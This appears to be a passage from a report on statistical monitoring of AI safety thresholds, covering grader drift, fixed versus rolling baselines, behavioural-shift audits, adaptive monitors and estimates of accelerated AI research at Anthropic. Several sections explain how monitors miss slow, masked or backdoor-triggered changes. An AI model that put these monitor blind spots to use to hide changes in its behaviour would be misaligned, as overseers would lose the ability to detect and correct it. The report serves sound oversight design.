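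A moving baseline can also hide a real increase in danger. For example, a stricter grader may cancel out a gain in ability, so these checks are still needed when the score is flat.

### When the grader changes

Many evaluations now use a language model as the grader, and a new version of that model can change the grades. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI reviewers for scientific papers, compared earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini. The share of papers they accepted fell by 52 and 53 percentage points, while rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. The study recommends fixing and reporting the grader's version, and checking any score threshold against human decisions for each version.

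New graders are not always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models grade the same research proposals. They distinguish three ways in which a grader can change:

- **The scale moves.** All the scores shift but their order stays the same, so the evaluator can convert old scores to the new scale. The change from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 was mostly of this kind, with scores about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient.
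- **The order changes.** No conversion formula can restore pairs that have swapped places, so the evaluator has to regrade the old outputs.
- **The grader stops discriminating.** Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. The evaluator should not use such a grader.

One suggestion is to audit a new grader with about 200 gradings of anchor items before it scores anything important. The anchors need to resemble the real material. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the anchors, but only 0.11 stricter on a wider pool, where the difference could have been chance.

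An audit before each switch doesn't help if a provider changes the grader without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) therefore mixes a fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchors, into the stream. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the grader's scores on them move away from the human labels, the grader has changed. One e-process monitors this gap and another monitors the product. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the product monitor does, or within a set period afterwards, the alarm is treated as a change in the grader.

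Li tested this on streams of 1,200 items, with 200 anchors and one anchor grading for every five items. When one Gemini model silently replaced another as the grader, the anchors detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. On the same anchor data, repeating an ordinary significance test after every observation, a common practice, raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of streams with no change.

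Evidence from the anchors must accumulate faster than evidence in the main monitor. With only 50 anchors and one grading per 20 items, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated grader changes to the product on the first dataset. Even with enough anchors, a finding that the grader changed doesn't rule out a change in the product. When Li simulated both changes at once, the version with more anchor data attributed the alarm to the grader in all 60 runs on that dataset, as the rule intends. A developer that then dismissed the alarm would miss a real product change every time, so it shouldregrade the recent outputs with a trusted grader first.

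### Linking old and new questions

A test's stated difficulty can go out of date within weeks. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a test with questions chosen so that the models available on 24 August 2026 would score between 47% and 75%. By 14 October, only 29 of 108 models were in that range, and the best scored 91.6%, although the test still separated models well.

Item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers, can put old and new questions on one scale. In the version that Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models, the probability of passing an item is

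P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty of the questions gets 50% right. On questions 1.5 units harder it would get only 18%, although its ability is unchanged. A new model that gets 50% on the harder questions would have scored 82% on the old ones.

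The formula also shows how saturation hides progress. A one-unit gain in ability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 90% only to 96%.

To find out how much harder the new questions are, the evaluator needs something common to both tests, such as a set of anchor questions or a group of models that take both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links the tests through models, which works better than it would with people because models don't get tired or improve with practice. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) starts with a reusable set of anchor questions and, when these become too easy for a model, generates new ones near the limit of the model's ability and places them on the same scale.

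Linking assumes that the anchors are as hard for new models as they were for old ones, relative to the other questions. Leaked anchors violate this assumption and make every new question look harder than it is, which inflates the ability estimates of new models. Evaluators should check whether a few anchors have become much easier than the rest. If all the anchors have leaked, evaluators can detect it only by testing older models on fresh questions.

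The questions must also measure the same ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained only 47% of the differences between models across their eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. A single "safety" scale would have lumped together abilities that move in different directions.

All of this requires results for individual questions, which developers often don't publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) links benchmarks using only average scores, an approach that also supports the capability trends in the next section. The paper acknowledges that, with this approach, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any data.

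### How a rolling baseline hides slow change

A developer may avoid some of these problems by comparing each model only with the one before, since the tools, questions and users will have changed little in between. But this rolling baseline can miss a change that is small at each step.

Suppose scores rise by 2 points per release, and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects an increase when the difference exceeds 1.645 × 4.2, or about 7 points. The test detects an increase about 12% of the time when the baseline is the previous release, which scores 2 points lower on average, and about 76% of the time when it is the model five releases back, which scores 10 points lower.

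Repeating the comparison at every release doesn't solve the problem. Over five releases, at least one comparison with the previous model flags a change about half the time, but the same procedure also flags one about 23% of the time when nothing has changed.

Paired comparisons, in which both models answer the same questions, help more because much of the noise affects both models equally and cancels out. With a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 4.2 to 2.3. The five-release comparison then fires over 99% of the time, but the comparison with the previous release still fires only 22% of the time.

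Some monitors use two rolling baselines. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendations, compares each run with the last seven days to detect sudden changes, and the last seven days with the last 30 to detect gradual ones. A one-point gap between the two averages triggers a warning. This catches slower changes than the seven-day baseline would alone, but it can still miss a slow, steady decline because both averages move. If a score fell by 0.05 points a day, it would lose 4.5 points in three months while the gap stayed below 0.6. Detecting steady declines of any speed requires a fixed baseline.

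### Comparing each version with a fixed model

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a sequential test around a fixed baseline and presented it at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The baseline model and the current model answer the same prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ, then bets on the next batch. After each prompt, the test multiplies the bettor's fortune by

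(1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(current score)) / e^ε

where φ is the network's output, limited to less than ½ in either direction. If the two models behave alike, the network can't expect to profit. The fortune is an e-process, and the test fires at $20, which keeps to the usual 5% limit on false alarms.

The tolerance parameter, ε, sets how large a difference the developer will accept between the two score distributions. To allow for this tolerance, the test divides the bettor's fortune by e^ε at every prompt. With ε at 0.0038, this division alone reduces the fortune by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts, so the network has to find a difference large enough to outweigh the reduction.

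They tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, which are small open models released in 2023 and 2024. Fine-tuning removed the models' safety training and produced ten altered versions of each. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the Llama versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three.

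The tolerance was set to 0.0038, the amount by which Llama 3's toxicity scores moved when only its sampling settings changed. Fine-tuning the model on five groups of ordinary tasks produced five versions with higher toxicity, and the test detected all five in every run at this tolerance. The detection rate fell at higher tolerances, as it should when a difference is within the permitted range. For one version, the test fired in 3 of 24 runs at settings where it should have fired at most 5% of the time, which could easily be chance.

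In a translation experiment, the tolerance was the difference that better prompting made to Llama 3. The test detected the switch to a stronger translation model in nearly every run after 100 prompts. The switch was an improvement, so an alarm means only that behaviour has changed by more than the tolerance. Someone still has to find out whether the change is dangerous.

The tolerance limits total change only if the baseline stays fixed. A developer that compared each version with the previous one could make 20 updates, each just within a tolerance of 0.0038, and end up 0.076 away from the original. That is the distance Richter and colleagues measured between Llama 3 and a version tuned to refuse less.

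The test can miss changes that affect very few prompts, such as a backdoor that responds to a secret phrase. It also needs a reliable scoring function, which may be hard to build for behaviours such as deception.

Later work has made it cheaper to detect whether a model has changed at all. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for over four months, using the probabilities the models gave to a single token. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also looks for any change, using only the models' outputs. These methods flag even harmless updates, so they make poor safety triggers but are better suited to checking that a reference model or grader on someone else's server is frozen.

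### Adapting to harmless shifts

A tolerance treats all changes of the same size alike. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, ICML 2025) presents a method for separating changes in a system's inputs, which the system may handle well, from changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

The monitor starts with a calibration set of cases with known outcomes. For each new case, it ranks the system's prediction error among the errors on the calibration cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a bettor can't expect to profit by betting on the next rank. The bettor's fortune is called a conformal test martingale, and it is another e-process.

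An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm over a harmless shift. Suppose a hospital uses a system to predict sepsis risk, and the hospital's patients become younger on average. Younger patients' risk is easier to predict, so the errors shrink and the ranks bunch at one end. WATCH gives more weight to the younger patients in the calibration set. If those patients resemble the new ones, the weighted ranks become evenly spread again and the bettor stops winning. If the new patients are unlike anyone in the calibration set, or if a new infection changes the risk for patients of the same age, reweighting doesn't even out the ranks and the fortune grows.

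A second martingale, computed only from the inputs, determines when the reweighting should start and helps explain alarms. If both martingales have risen, the inputs have probably shifted too far. If only the main one has risen, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

On medical-survey data with a harmless shift towards younger, better-educated patients, the ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms and WATCH did not. On slightly corrupted images, WATCH reduced the average number of unnecessary alarms from 25.4 to 7.3 in one dataset and from 34.3 to 12.2 in another. WATCH missed slightly more real changes than the ordinary martingale in these mild settings, but fewer when the corruption was severe.

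On three tabular datasets, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to raise an alarm for harmful changes. An earlier betting method that tracks the prediction error directly took 537, 603 and 803. The ordinary martingale was as fast as WATCH, so on these data reweighting reduced unnecessary alarms without slowing detection. WATCH's advantage over the earlier method was much smaller for versions that control the average run length, and disappeared on one dataset.

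Prinster and colleagues tested small neural networks and list language models and AI agents as future work. Since 2025 they have corrected their original theorem, which omitted a condition on how new data may depend on the order of past data. Without that condition, a bettor could profit when the null hypothesis was true. Their experiments meet the condition, but they use one fixed calibration set after adaptation begins, so the exact guarantee also requires that set to be very large.

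*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) adds evidence on gradual changes, using a monitor that checks whether a model's predicted probabilities still match outcomes. The monitor detected about 96% of changes in each of three scenarios, but the average delay was 77 observations for a sudden change, 189 for a slow one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the data and spread.

For a safety commitment, the main weakness of WATCH is that it can treat a dangerous shift in inputs as harmless. If more users start asking for help with weapons, and the system responds to each kind of request as it did before, the inputs have shifted but the relationship between requests and responses has not. WATCH could adapt and raise no alarm while the number of dangerous answers rises. A developer should therefore treat an alarm from the inputs-only martingale as an alert in its own right.

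### When adaptation absorbs the signal

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, calculates how much evidence an adaptive monitor loses. The monitor raises its alarm threshold slightly after every alarm and lowers it slightly after every quiet observation, so that alarms settle at a chosen rate, such as 10%. In the paper's worked example, a sudden permanent rise of one standard deviation in the scores causes exactly 20 extra alarms in total. The alarm rate then returns to 10%, even though the scores stay high.

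A gradual rise in scores is harder to detect than a sudden one. If scores climb by 0.001 standard deviations per observation, the alarm rate settles at 12%, however far they climb. In one simulation, a sudden rise of four standard deviations pushed the recent alarm rate to 26%, while a gradual rise of eight standard deviations never pushed it above 14%.

Atarmla also proves a limit that applies to every monitor. Suppose harmless drift can move a score by up to one point a month in either direction, and the monitor must keep its false-alarm rate under all such drift. A dangerous rise of two points a month, combined with a harmless fall of one point a month, produces the same scores as a harmless rise of one point a month. No statistical method, including e-processes, can distinguish the two cases from the score alone. A monitor may therefore be unable to detect dangerous changes up to twice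 as fast as the drift it has to tolerate, however large those changes eventually become.

This is a worst case, since harmless drift may rarely go in the direction that hides the danger. Developers can reduce the problem by measuring the harmless drift separately. If anchors show that the grader became one point stricter this month, developers no longer have to set the monitor to tolerate every grader drift of that size.

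A monitored system can also erase the evidence of a change by adapting to it. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) applied a CUSUM to the errors of a classifier that keeps learning. After a sudden change, the classifier often recovered before the CUSUM reached its alarm threshold. At one threshold, the CUSUM missed 8% of changes that raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50, because the classifier adapted faster to larger changes.

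A developer that patches its safeguards whenever users find a jailbreak could see the same pattern. The patches reduce harm, but they may also keep the monitor from ever collecting enough incidents to trigger a wider investigation. The developer could preserve the evidence by running a frozen copy of the old safeguards on the same requests without letting it act on them. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) studied agents that monitor their own prediction errors. It found that some failed before any internal monitor could respond, and concluded that they need outside monitoring.

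### Who may reset a baseline

A developer that resets its baseline at every release is in effect using a rolling baseline, so resets need rules. The two good reasons to reset are a change in the measurement itself, such as a new grader, and an investigation's finding that a shift was harmless. A more capable model is not a good reason, because the trigger should detect that improvement. Frequent alarms aren't a good reason either, until someone has found their cause.

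Before a reset, the developer should run both the old and new measurements on the same models or stored outputs. Suppose the alert level is 44 and the new grader scores six points lower, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The equivalent level is 38, but the true difference could plausibly be as large as 8.5 points. A developer more worried about missing a crossing than about false alarms would set the new level at 35.5.

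The reset should add a new baseline and keep the old one. For a capability threshold, the developer should keep comparing new models with the original reference model, even if it also uses a recent model to look for sudden changes. This requires preserving the reference model's weights, prompts, tools and outputs, and the version of the grader. Accumulated evidence should also carry over, because resetting a CUSUM to zero when the grader changes would discard any progress toward an alarm. An e-process can continue from its current value if the new bets are fair under a null hypothesis restated for the new grader.

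A baseline reset should not take effect while an alarm is under investigation. The evaluation team can propose a reset, but someone whose product launch doesn't depend on the result should approve it, preferably without knowing whether it would silence an alarm. A public log of each reset's date, reason, and before-and-after scores would let outsiders track the total change. Google's framework also allows alert thresholds to move. Several moves could each be reasonable and still add up to a much weaker trigger, so a developer should also limit how far a threshold can move in total without outside review.

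## Detecting that AI progress has sped up

Some commitments depend on how fast models improve. The baseline is then a trend, and the evaluator has to detect a change in its slope. The best-documented example is Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the July 2026 version of the company's policy sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI automating research, and not from faster growth in computing or other inputs.

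### From "not yet" to a determination

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk from automated research was very low, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR also objected that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

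In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Claude was writing most of the code merged into the company's production codebases. The company's clearest evaluations had saturated, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The private version of the report expressed less certainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR later calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

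In the first week of November, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR published two documents. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the speed-up. On 10 November, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to have in future.

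For the assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the benchmark estimate behind this judgment was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

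Within three months, the published statements moved from "not yet" to "may imminently" to a reported crossing of the threshold, while the estimates all stayed just below two. If the leading indicator was about as noisy as METR's benchmark estimate, a company whose pace had exactly doubled would get a figure below 1.97 about 46% of the time, so 1.97 is almost no evidence that the company was under the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

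The threshold's wording leaves unclear how to treat such a result. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 rules out an unchanged pace but leaves open whether the pace has doubled. A company could keep waiting if it has promised to act when a doubling is shown, but should already have acted if it has promised to act unless it can rule one out. The phrases "observe or expect" and "plausibly" suggest the second, more cautious reading, though neither states a probability.

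### What the index measures

METR's estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). ECI uses item response theory, the method for linking old and new questions, to combine many benchmarks into one score per model. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, any subset of the benchmarks is enough to place a model on the scale. AECI adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch's public ones.

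The index is useful for tracking trends because it saturates more slowly than a single benchmark. But progress can be called "twice as fast" only if a ten-point gain means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which test results alone cannot guarantee. Suppose four models released six months apart score 0, 10, 20 and 30. Someone who thinks the gaps in difficulty between the hardest questions should be twice as large could score the same models 0, 10, 20 and 40. The ranking is unchanged, but the gain in the last six months is now twice the gain in each earlier six-month period.

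METR's estimate has this problem. When METR varied its analysis, including the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves this uncertainty out. According to Brinsa, it also leaves out the choice of which models to include, and covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

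Scores at the top of the scale are also the least reliable, because few questions are hard enough to separate the best models. This weakens the evidence of a speed-up, most of which comes from the newest models. METR found that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

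### How long a new slope takes to show

The standard method is segmented regression, which fits one straight line to the scores before a break date τ and another to the scores after it:

before the break: score = a + bt + noise

from the break onwards: score = a + bt + c + d(t − τ) + noise

Here b is the old slope, c is any one-off jump at the break, and d is the change in slope. The speed-up is (b + d)/b, so the slope doubles when d equals b.

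Suppose a developer releases a model every two months, each score has noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, and progress speeds up from 1.25 points a month to 2.5. These numbers are realistic. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the recent trend on METR's AECI graph as 29 points a year, or about 2.4 a month. Epoch AI's public index gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, with an interval from 129.9 to 138.7.

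For n releases spaced two months apart, the standard error of the new slope is

3 / √(n(n² − 1)/3)

Six months after the change, the developer has four releases, counting the one at the break. The standard error is 3/√20, or 0.67 points a month, so a slope increase of 1.25 is about 1.9 standard errors. After twelve months there are seven releases, the standard error is 0.28, and the increase is about 4.4 standard errors. Waiting helps so much because later releases add data and lie further from the break, where the old and new trends have had longer to diverge. Monthly releases would help less, raising the six-month figure only from 1.9 to 2.2 standard errors.

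These figures assume that the evaluator knows the old slope, but it is usually an estimate too. The last two columns of the table show the results when the old slope is estimated from ten earlier releases over 18 months, about as long as METR's baseline period. Both columns use a 5% limit on false alarms.

| Months since the change | Standard errors above a known old slope | Standard errors above an estimated old slope | Chance of detection if the break date is known | Chance of detection with ten possible dates |
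|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 57% | 22% |
| 8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 80% | 47% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 94% | 72% |
| 12 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 98% | 89% |

Uncertainty about the old slope barely affects the question of whether progress has sped up at all, but it matters much more for whether the rate of progress has doubled. If the old and new slopes are estimated at exactly 1.25 and 2.5 after a year, the 95% interval for the speed-up factor runs from 1.4 to 2.9. After six months, it runs from 0.9 to 3.4.

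Waiting longer can't fully solve this, because the old period will never produce more data. Even if the developer knew the new slope exactly, the interval would still run from 1.6 to 2.7. If a trigger is set at twice an earlier pace, the trend alone may therefore never show clearly whether it has been met. A developer could avoid this by stating the threshold as an absolute pace, such as 2.5 points a month. Uncertainty about the old slope would then affect where the developer sets the threshold, but not whether later models have crossed it.

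Someone who takes METR's interval at face value and had no prior opinion should put the chance that the pace had at least doubled at roughly 40%. Under the rule for acting on current evidence, acting is then right if a false alarm is less than about two-thirds as bad as a missed crossing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anyone who shared that view would start from a lower probability of a doubling.

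### A jump or a faster trend

A developer that trains a much larger model may gain several months' progress at once and then continue at its old pace. Such a jump can be dangerous and may cross some other threshold, but it isn't a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

The regression can mistake a one-time jump in scores for a faster trend. Many versions assume that the new line starts where the old one ends, which sets c, the jump term, to zero. When this assumption is true, it makes the test much more powerful. In the example, the evidence after six months rises from 1.9 standard errors to 3.1. But suppose the slope never changed and the scores just jumped by 5 points, about four months' progress at the old pace. A regression without c would estimate that the slope had risen by about 1.1 points a month, which is 2.7 standard errors above zero. Including c removes this error, but the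 test then takes longer to detect a real speedup.

Anthropic's unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which makes it hard to argue that scores jumped with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept their old pace. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue this from the public models alone. Including recent internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9. METR also considered a lasting change more plausible once it had the newer models.

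The change could also be a mixture of a jump and a steeper slope. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matched the data quite well. That slope would be a large acceleration but would not meet a threshold of two. The fit was informal, made by eye with help from an AI model, but it illustrates the main weakness of the benchmark evidence.

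The choice of models matters for the same reason. A trend line fitted to each developer's largest models can differ from one fitted to all the models it trains, because a larger model family may be introduced partway through the period. Outsiders also may not know which models exist. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had a model apparently more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. METR dated such models by when they became available to most Anthropic employees. Anyone relying on public launches would have detected the change later or mistaken it for a jump.

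### When nobody knows the break date

The table's last column corrects for choosing the break date after seeing the data, a problem that also arises with METR's graph. October 2025 looks like a natural break partly because people have already seen the scores. An evaluator who tries ten dates and keeps the most striking one has ten chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction raises the cutoff from 1.64 standard errors to 2.58. In the example, the average result passes the lower cutoff after six months and the higher one after ten. The evaluator will also tend to overestimate the change in slope, because they picked the date that made the two periods look most different.

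Bonferroni is stricter than necessary because neighbouring dates divide the data in nearly the same way. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gives cutoffs for the largest test statistic over a range of dates. Searching the middle 70% of dates for a change in one coefficient raises the two-sided 5% cutoff from about two standard errors to about three. These cutoffs assume large samples without trends, so they don't apply directly to a dozen model scores that climb over time. An evaluator with such data should simulate many histories with a steady slope and the same release dates, search each one for a break, and set the cutoff from the results.

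There may also be more than one break. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up in April 2024, and was almost twice as fast over the next two years as over the previous two. A regression that allows only one break could miss a later acceleration, or place its date somewhere between the two. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) provides a method for finding several breaks. The method finds the break dates that leave the smallest total squared error, then tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than chance would. Each segment needs a minimum number of observations, which a developer with six releases a year will struggle to supply.

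Progress might also accelerate gradually, without a break. In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted several candidate curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of its four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. This test penalises flexible curves that merely fit noise. It doesn't establish that future progress will follow the curve that predicted best, which matters most for a hyperbola because it rises without limit as it approaches a particular date.

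All of these methods are designed for a finished set of data, so a developer that reruns them after each release increases the chance of a false alarm. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, Stinchcombe and White, 1996) addresses this problem. The evaluator estimates the old relationship from a historical period, then tracks the accumulated forecast errors on new data. The alarm boundary widens over time so that the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm stays near a chosen limit. A change that comes late in monitoring takes longer to detect, as with the e-processes for a risk limit. The method also requires the historical period to be stable. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, a possibility METR raises, a return to normal could look like an acceleration.

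The betting approach would be easy to audit here. Before each release, the evaluator publishes two forecasts of its score, one from the old trend and one from a trend twice as steep, and then multiplies the likelihood ratios together as scores arrive. In the example, if the old trend is known and there is no jump, the product passes 20 after about six months on average. The forecasts would have to allow for a jump to keep a single large model from triggering the alarm, but this would slow detection.

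Anthropic's threshold also lets the company act on progress it forecasts. Like a safety buffer, this can make up for some of the detection delay. But a forecast that only extends the existing trend contains no new evidence, so counting an expected model as another data point would make the company too confident. Early training results from an unfinished model do contain new evidence. When the company bases a determination on future models, it should therefore state which kind of forecast it used. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it has new evidence or has just become more willing to act.

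### Why attribution needs more than a trend

Epoch's finding for April 2024 shows why the threshold has a second condition. The pace rose by 90%, close to the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. *METR Time Horizons* describes a similar pattern in the length of tasks that models can complete, which was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing costs. A slope test would detect such a speed-up but would not show whether AI had done any of the research.

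Overall growth can appear to speed up even when no single developer has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate rose towards tenfold, although neither company needed to grow faster. An index of the best models can also appear to speed up if a fast-improving developer takes the lead from a slower one.

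Comparing Anthropic with other developers can't show how much AI contributed to its acceleration, because the other developers use AI in their research too. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This may be because the index underrates Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

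METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. If so, Anthropic may have met the condition on the pace of progress some time before it met the condition on attributing the acceleration to AI, and even error-free scores could not have shown when it had met both.

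Training compute isn't the only computing that matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers also need computing to test their ideas, and that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. The post uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

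If labour, including AI labour, and R&D compute both grow by the same extra factor, labour accounts for 55% of the increase in logarithmic terms. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half.

Whether this undermines the determination depends on what "attributable" means. If AI made the extra computing worth buying, the whole increase is arguably attributable to AI, because it would have been much smaller without AI. But Anthropic's condition separates AI automation from acceleration in compute, which suggests that the extra computing should not count. The policy could remove the ambiguity by specifying a comparison, such as with how fast progress would be if researchers lost access to AI but kept the same computing and staff.

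### What staff productivity can and cannot add

Measures of productivity inside the company are closer to the cause of a speed-up, but they measure overall progress less directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

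Researchers can become much more than twice as productive without doubling the pace of AI progress. Cotra notes that capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so if only software speeds up, its pace must more than double for overall progress to double. It must triple if software supplied half of earlier progress, or rise 2.5 times if software supplied two-thirds. Better software also depends on computing for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two are equally important, the gain in labour must be roughly the square of the gain in software. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra estimates that researchers' productivity would have to rise four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

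In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well, but the fit is weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. With equal exponents and software supplying half of progress, a 12-fold gain would make overall progress 2.2 times as fast, ignoring the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If staff overestimated their gain threefold, the true gain would be fourfold, and progress would be only 1.5 times as fast. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration.

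Anthropic could get better evidence by randomly assigning some research projects to use its newest model and others to use an older one, then comparing how much each group improved training efficiency per month and per unit of computing. The projects would need to be long enough for bottlenecks to appear, because a model that writes an experiment's code in an hour doesn't shorten a three-week training run. Using an older model could slow some projects while the company is competing with other labs, and ideas would spread between the groups. But even a small trial would test whether newer models speed up research more directly than another year of benchmark scores.

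Outsiders can't check much of the existing evidence. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers, which is a real danger if the findings are correct. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant despite these limits. That seems right, but readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

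### Pacing development by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text.

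A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If the tokens that actually follow have probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

A model that always gives the correct token a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10. If the chance rises to 12.5%, the perplexity falls to 8. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that developers minimise when they first train a model on text.

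This measure would ease several problems with capability indices. An evaluator can use millions of tokens, so there is very little sampling noise, and a model doesn't reach a perfect score as it does on a benchmark. Less noise would also shorten the delay. If the noise in the earlier example fell from 3 points to 1, the new slope would be 3.5 standard errors above a known old slope after four months, compared with 1.2 before. Some scatter would remain even with exact measurement, because models differ in size and purpose.

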